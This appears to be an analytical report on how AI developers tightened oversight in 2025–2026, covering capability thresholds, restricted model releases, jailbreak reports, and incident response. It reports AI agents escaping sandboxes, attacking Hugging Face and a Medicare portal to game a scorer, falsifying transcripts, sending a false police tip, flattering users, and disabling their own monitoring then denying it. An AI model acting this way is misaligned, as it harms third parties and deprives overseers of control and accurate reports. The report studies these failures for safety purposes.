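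Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold that it didn't need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, but it had improved on tasks that stood in for parts of biological weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to have ASL-3 ready for its next top model whether or not the tests required it, partly to practice running the safeguards. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on those tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 but not for ASL-3, and said it might turn the new protections off if further testing showed that the model didn't need them.

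The main addition was a set of classifiers that scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic's expert advisers thought a model would add most to the danger by helping with long, failure-prone work over many sessions, so the company concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which reliably get that kind of help from a model. It was not much concerned about single facts that anyone can look up. The slower monitoring and rapid response that Anthropic had planned in 2024 backed up the classifiers. The company offered rewards to outsiders who reported universal jailbreaks and aimed to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions.

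Anthropic also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. Many were standard practice, such as requiring two people to authorise access. A less common one limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, giving the company a better chance of noticing.

Nobody has settled whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The most direct evidence is the Active Site trial, in which novices with AI did no better on the core laboratory tasks than those without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* does report a trend in AI's favour, with the AI group ahead on 16 of 17 narrower measures. But the same people produced all 17 measures, so this is weaker evidence than a lead on independent measures would be. The trial was also limited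 to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), and a person determined to make a weapon could spend far longer.

Novices working at a computer benefited much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test that OpenAI's o3 had done well on, novices averaged 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without.

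By the cost rule, Anthropic did not need to settle the matter before acting, because the possible loss was enormous and the company later called the cost of ASL-3 reasonable. Ending the precaution is harder, because Anthropic would have to show that a model was safely below the threshold, and each new model makes that more difficult. The company has never announced that it was turning off ASL-3 because it was not needed. In June 2026 it went further and routed most biology and chemistry requests made to its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, to an older model. Anthropic said it was no longer certain a narrow filter was enough.

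### The restriction of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human guidance. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The company said it would release models of this class more widely once it had filters that could block their most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to test them first on a less capable model.

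Anthropic was much more confident in this case than it had been with Claude Opus 4, because it had seen the model demonstrate the dangerous capability. But no capability threshold required the restriction. GovAI points out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had removed cyber operations from its scaling policy, which had listed them as a capability under "active assessment".

The case for delay was unusually good. Anthropic reported that over 99 per cent of the flaws had not yet been repaired. Waiting would provide the information that Arrow and Fisher had in mind, and it would also allow time for repairs, each of which would reduce the danger.

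Critics doubted that the danger was as great as Anthropic suggested. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic had published the model's successes but not how often it reported flaws in sound code, and a model that raises thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through them. They thought the company was trying to act responsibly, but they objected to a private firm deciding alone whose systems to defend first, and wanted independent audits and access for academic researchers.

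The most widely cited technical objection came from *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by Fort, whose company, AISLE, runs a competing system for finding flaws. Fort gave small, cheap models the sections of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and they recovered much of the same analysis. But as *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes, those models had been given context and hints, and finding a flaw in a short marked passage is much easier than finding it in an entire operating system. In a follow-up test, Fort showed six of the models a repaired version of one piece of code, and only one recognised every time that the flaw had gone. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the writer Newport described a sixteen-point improvement on one benchmark as "solid incremental progress".

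Independent tests soon produced evidence for both sides. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

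A month later, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute had also shortened its estimate of how long AI's cyber abilities take to double, from eight months to 4.7 months between November and February, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster rate.

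The fullest review of the dispute is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use, so some of the rise may have come from increased searching rather than the model's greater skill. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools.

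On balance, the restriction looks justified, although Anthropic's announcement probably gave the model too much credit for finding flaws. The clearest advance was in writing working exploits, which favours attackers because they need an exploit, while defenders can often repair a flaw without one, as Fort acknowledges.

It is unclear whether the restriction prevented any attacks. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. That launch is the closest thing this case has to a control group, but the comparison is too loose to settle the question. Some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Epoch AI found that the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better at building exploits. OpenAI had also been strengthening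 its cyber safeguards with each release.

If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, holding it back could give defenders only about that long before other developers caught up. Nine weeks into that period, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with classifiers that passed risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It had doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. Testers in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic gave only vetted users access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. By then Project Glasswing had grown to roughly 200 partners, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

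Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. In April, Anthropic had stated its condition for a wider release, which makes the reversal less surprising, but Anthropic itself decided that it had met the condition.

### A government tightens on a jailbreak report

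On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government imposed a much blunter restriction, barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everybody. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

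Nobody had reported an attack, so the signal was a near miss, and it seems to have been a weak signal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. The report of the technique also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tried could reproduce, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these findings are right, the suspension withheld almost nothing that attackers could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, although government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were very strong. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests.

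The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a scale with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion. A scale like this could make near misses much more useful as triggers for tighter oversight, provided someone other than the developer can check the scores.

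Anthropic still restricts access to its most capable cyber tools, but the restriction has become routine. In October 2026 the company opened a programme with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI acted on Astra within days of seeing the results. On the night of 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability, the higher of its two danger levels. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

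OpenAI's Critical level applies during development, so the company had to tighten oversight of its own staff's use of Astra. It required isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the weights, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. The monitors read the model's reasoning and can have risky activity interrupted.

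On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Astra had a perfect score on a public benchmark, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on the new test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra against well-defended software, where it found and exploited previously unknown flaws.

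Anthropic and OpenAI both began by saying that they could not rule out a dangerous ability. OpenAI had an answer in 25 days, while Anthropic still lacked one after nine months. Much of the difference is probably due to the fact that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity risks and Anthropic for biological ones. A tester can find out on a computer the same day whether an exploit works, but the equivalent test in biology is a long laboratory trial whose result is still open to argument. A precautionary measure can therefore be brief in cybersecurity, but in biology a company should expect to keep it for years.

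OpenAI both issued the warning and confirmed it. In August it said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, but its September announcement included no results from these groups. OpenAI had commercial reasons to avoid the label, which makes the finding more believable, though being known for the most powerful model also has some commercial value.

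OpenAI says only that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. It is hard to tell how much of that delay came from the classification, because OpenAI had already paused some of the model's training after the Hugging Face break-in. When it announced the coming release, OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Other defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and accounts OpenAI judged higher-risk would get more refusals. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves about one in twelve for the classifiers and monitoring to catch.

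### Capability concerns and alignment failures

OpenAI's September announcement also called Astra its most aligned model to date. Less than four weeks later, it emerged that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to a Reuters report of 28 September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

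Google limited the release of Gemini 4 Argon in the same month because of a different concern, that people could misuse the model's capabilities. Restricting access makes sense for that concern. A hospital's security team can use a powerful hacking tool to protect the hospital, and the danger is mostly that a criminal will get it too. Vetting users does much less about a model that deceives people or exceeds its instructions, because it may do so with an honest user. It may even do more damage with trusted users, who tend to give a model more access to their systems. The company has to retrain such a model, monitor it very closely or withhold it.

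Good behaviour in an alignment test is weaker evidence than success in a capability test, because the model may have recognised the test and behaved well for that reason. A model that builds a working exploit certainly has the ability, even if it recognised the test. OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra very hard tasks with an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never tried. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had more reason to act on Astra's failures than to relax because of its clean record. It accordingly planned to release Astra with monitors that look for misaligned actions.

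### Why Anthropic moved away from hard thresholds

Anthropic's difficulty with Claude Opus 4 helped to change its whole policy. The company had expected that a model would eventually cross a recognisable threshold and that it would respond with the next tier of safeguards. It had also expected the crossing to help persuade other companies and governments to act. When it published version 3 in February 2026, Anthropic said this had partly worked, because the policy had led it to build better filters and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months.

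But the line turned out to be a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not make a strong case that the risk was either low or high. That uncertainty was enough to justify precautions inside the company, but it was a poor basis for asking governments to restrict a whole industry.

Slower tests did not solve the problem. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so a company that waits for the results will only have evidence about earlier models. The Active Site trial, for example, ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February.

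The higher tiers also called for safeguards that no company could provide alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND calls that level of security "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher tiers loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

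The new policy replaces the higher tiers with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding public goals on which Anthropic grades itself. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of its models and the safeguards in place. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its competitors lagged behind, but it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also dropped an intermediate threshold that had required a written case that the risks were acceptable once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher.

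Karnofsky, who led this revision at Anthropic, defends it mainly by arguing that the old promises distorted the company's judgement. If a company has to stop work when it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. Karnofsky therefore sees an advantage in Risk Reports being unable to block a release, because the people writing them can be frank without setting off a crisis. He also thinks that a goal the company can reach will motivate its staff more than one that looks hopeless, and that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to less careful rivals.

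The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the earlier policy was useful because it constrained Anthropic. People had relied on its promises when making important decisions. Under the new policy, Anthropic must make a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but, Mowshowitz writes, "They decide what is a good argument." The policy doesn't require anything to happen before a release. Even somebody who trusts Anthropic to judge its own arguments might not trust every competitor that copies the policy. Mowshowitz accepts that Risk Reports will probably be more honest if they can't block anything, and welcomes a rule that the board must approve some decisions to proceed.

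GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, initially disliked the change but later became cautiously favourable. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They value the new reports because these cover models used only inside the company and explain why it decided to go ahead. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They add that if competition is the real obstacle, the company should press harder for regulation that binds everyone.

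Karnofsky's argument is persuasive for measures as burdensome as a long pause, where an enormous decision would depend on an ambiguous test result, but much less persuasive as a reason to require no check before a release. ASL-3 worked despite the ambiguity because its burden was manageable, and requiring the board to approve any model above a certain level would be less burdensome still. GovAI suggests such a rule and Mowshowitz wants something similar, though they disagree on most other points.

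Anthropic's conduct since then partly supports each side. It restricted Mythos Preview within six weeks although no threshold obliged it to, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models, so a company without hard commitments may still hold back. But a company can lift a voluntary restriction whenever it chooses, and written commitments have not been very durable either. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in something like an extreme emergency. The second version also allowed this whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and the third removed the implied promise to pause.

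## Cases in which companies tightened oversight after an incident

The value of reacting to an incident depends mainly on how much of the harm the company can still prevent. In the cost rule, this depends on d, the share of the harm that occurs before the company contains the incident. The table gives the dates of five incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, with the time since onset in brackets. Blanks mark unknown dates.

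| Incident | Onset | First signal | Recognition | Containment | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Testers' doubts before release | 27 April (3 days) | 29 April (5 days) | 29 April (5 days) |
| Hugging Face break-in | 12 May 2026 | Late May (about 2 weeks) | 19 July (68 days) | 20 July (69 days) | 21 July (70 days) |
| Medicare portal breach | 18 June 2026 | | By 12 August (55 days) | | 24 September (98 days) |
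| Claude's intrusion during a cyber test | January 2026 | | August (about 7 months) | | 9 September (about 8 months) |
| Claude's false police tip | July 2026 | | | | 9 October (10 to 14 weeks) |

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

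OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a fairly candid account of how the update got through. The company's standard behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. No release test tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The only warning came from the experts who chat with each model before release, some of whom said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided that their impressions did not outweigh the test results.

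The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the test might well have come out the same way whether or not the model was sycophantic. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward, which had limited flattery. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their approval will produce a flattering model, and an A/B test that measures approval will score that model well.

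OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, monitored use of the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI published its first statement late on 29 April. By then, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), there had been widespread reports of excessive flattery.

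OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch on qualitative evidence alone, even when the A/B results were good. It began adding sycophancy tests, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates. An expert tester's unease could now be grounds for blocking a launch. The reliability of that signal depends on how often testers feel the same unease about models that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI gave no figure for that.

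OpenAI also expects some problems to emerge only when people use its models. People had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous. Testers who looked only at the model could have missed this added risk.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face had a much longer history. OpenAI was training and testing several research models in sandboxes, and it meant many of the agents to have no contact with one another or with the internet. On 12 May 2026 an agent left a message for others on an internal server. OpenAI's technical report traces related activity back to a stray file on 20 April and a failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May, so even the date of onset is partly a matter of judgement. Together with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it gives roughly this sequence:

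- *Late May.* Agents reached the internet. One OpenAI team saw an agent doing this and using the message board, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant the messages were.
- *27 June.* A security alert led staff to a test of cyberattack skills. They worked out that its agents were exchanging messages and moving beyond their own part of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
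- *4 to 7 July.* The agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI discovered that somebody had taken control of it, rebuilt it with tighter access, and resumed testing on 7 July.
- *8 to 13 July.* Agents got back onto the internet within about a day of the restart. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- *16 and 17 July.* Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.
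- *19 to 21 July.* Another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests. On 20 July staff connected the agents with the break-in and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI told the public.

The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before the last alert. For that part of the harm, d was about 1, and OpenAI's response could protect only OpenAI itself and any later victims. The alert came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and staff found the connection to Hugging Face while investigating that attack.

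The delay probably made the model worse, too. An unnoticed fault stays much the same in a finished model but can grow in one that is still learning. When an agent in training got a better score by going outside its limits, the training process rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the break-in.

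OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans. The monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That finding deserves some caution because "current" means August 2026, after OpenAI had used what it learned from the break-in to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Staff also might not have acted on an earlier alert. On 27 June they received an alert, correctly identified much of what the agents were doing, and let them carry on. An earlier alert would have helped only with a clear rule about what to do next, such as OpenAI's new expectation that staff will pause an activity if they cannot clear a severe alert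 within 30 minutes.

OpenAI had switched off several other safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. When it later repeated such tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Measuring full abilities requires turning some safeguards off, but monitoring need not block anything the test is meant to measure, so that aim does not explain why monitoring was absent.

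The tests added to the danger. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. These 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely, instead of trying increasingly questionable ways to finish it.

### The pause and the restart

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. By 25 July it had also stopped all training and use of the main model involved and models derived from it.

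OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI says that when it restarted, it gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to the more secure systems. It now requires monitoring for any training or testing that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, while OpenAI used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

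The effects of the incident are hard to separate from those of the Astra finding on 6 August. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Fortune describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its development over safety. The first shutdowns came in July, before the Astra finding, so the incident must explain those, but OpenAI has not said which of the later measures it would have taken without the finding.

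### METR's independent account

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

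METR's account broadly fits OpenAI's but differs on the agents' aim. OpenAI emphasises that they were trying to cheat by looking up solutions, while METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. An agent that only wants an answer may stop when it finds one, but many of these agents already had the answers and kept going because they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI also describes this belief and says it was wrong.

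METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but a company that uses monitoring to decide when to tighten oversight needs to know that its records are accurate.

METR could not check some of the most important claims about oversight. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies, so OpenAI is the only source for the late-May sighting and for the estimate that monitors would have given a day's warning. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. It also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the enormous transcripts, and it says these agents are often unreliable.

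OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wanted the law to require it if companies would not agree.

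METR has called on companies to track such incidents systematically and to let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to test explanations of the agents' behaviour, which is difficult to do from transcripts alone.

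### Breaches that took months to find

On 18 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or other personal information.

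OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there read the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and the government announced it on 24 September, as Coker (2026) reported that day in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

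Detection took up to 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email, and notification took at least 29. OpenAI said it had wanted to send a detailed account after finishing its investigation, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). For those last 29 days, the people who could repair the government server did not know about a weakness that OpenAI knew about, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

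Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. It named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*).

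OpenAI had disclosed the other two incidents much faster. It acknowledged the GPT-4o problem two days after recognising it, and its part in the Hugging Face break-in one day after discovering it. Outsiders already knew about both, because users were complaining about GPT-4o and Hugging Face had announced the break-in, whereas only OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they give some reason to doubt that companies will report an incident quickly when nobody else has noticed it.

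OpenAI has since disclosed many more cases, bringing the total to 19 by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most of them happened in May or June. A burst of disclosures in autumn can therefore reflect an earlier burst of incidents or a more thorough search, so anyone using the count to decide when to tighten oversight would need to check when the incidents happened.

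A review can easily miss an incident, as Anthropic's did. On 30 July, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases but had overlooked another set in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

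The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan picked out 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. In all four, Claude was told in the test's instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, so the models did not need to break out of anything to get online.

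Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less serious behaviour on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, got round limits on its access to the web or to restricted data, and submitted sensitive forms when it should not have. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police treated the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

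Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal effect, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked their security and monitoring. A Korean summary of the findings, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. Clearer instructions would make testing safer, but users give agents vague tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and filters.

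These delays were long mainly because the companies had kept records without examining them promptly. Statistical methods for detecting a change in a rate would have helped little, since a single false tip among millions of transcripts hardly changes any rate. A monitor has to detect the individual action, preferably before the model carries it out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. This should shorten the detection delay from months to seconds for the behaviour it detects, but a false police tip sent through an ordinary web form might not resemble an escape attempt, so the classifier could miss it.

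### Did the incidents reveal anything new?

These incidents are evidence for tightening oversight earlier if the companies failed to use safeguards and warnings they already had. But if the companies learned something from the incidents that no forecast or test could have revealed, some of the tightening could only have come after harm.

The Hugging Face break-in was arguably new. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents found unknown weaknesses in it. METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, so tests of a single isolated agent would have underestimated them. One investigator, who had studied AI risks professionally, still titled a personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Researchers also think that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve, according to Axios' *AI's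 agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

People inside OpenAI had noticed important parts of this behaviour by late May and again on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. The company had monitors but did not run them on these tests. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, so the general problem was familiar. Anthropic's four intrusions began with a configuration mistake. OpenAI's expert testers had sensed something was wrong with GPT-4o before its release.

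The evidence for neglected safeguards is stronger as an explanation of why the harm occurred. Staff seem to have learned from the Hugging Face incident what the earlier signals meant. Messages between agents would have alarmed staff after July, but those who saw such messages in June had no example of where they could lead, and evidently judged them less serious than interrupting a test.

This distinction matters more for disruptive measures than for easy ones. OpenAI had already decided that monitoring was worthwhile for other work, so it hardly needed a catastrophe to justify extending it to tests of cyberattack skills that ran with several safeguards off. A two-week pause in training is much harder to justify based on some odd messages. Before July, a manager proposing a pause would have had to rely on a forecast that many colleagues might reasonably have doubted.

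Later events suggest that applying the known safeguards won't be enough. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two recent cases on 20 October in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents could just have been harmlessly over-persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation. Monitors that would have caught the July behaviour may therefore need protection from the models they watch.

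### When a rollback works

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own servers and still had a previous version that behaved better. Most of the harm depended on people continuing to use the new version, so withdrawing it prevented further damage. However, the rollback could not help people who had already acted on bad advice.

Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute remarked that OpenAI could not have rolled back GPT-4o if it had been an open-source model. OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but anyone who preferred the flattering one could have kept it.

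A company may have trouble withdrawing a model even from its own staff. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the Hugging Face break-in. Six days later they found another, low-traffic version still running. OpenAI also had to stop models derived from the original and remove copies from their usual storage. A rollback plan for internal models therefore needs a reliable list of every copy and derived model.

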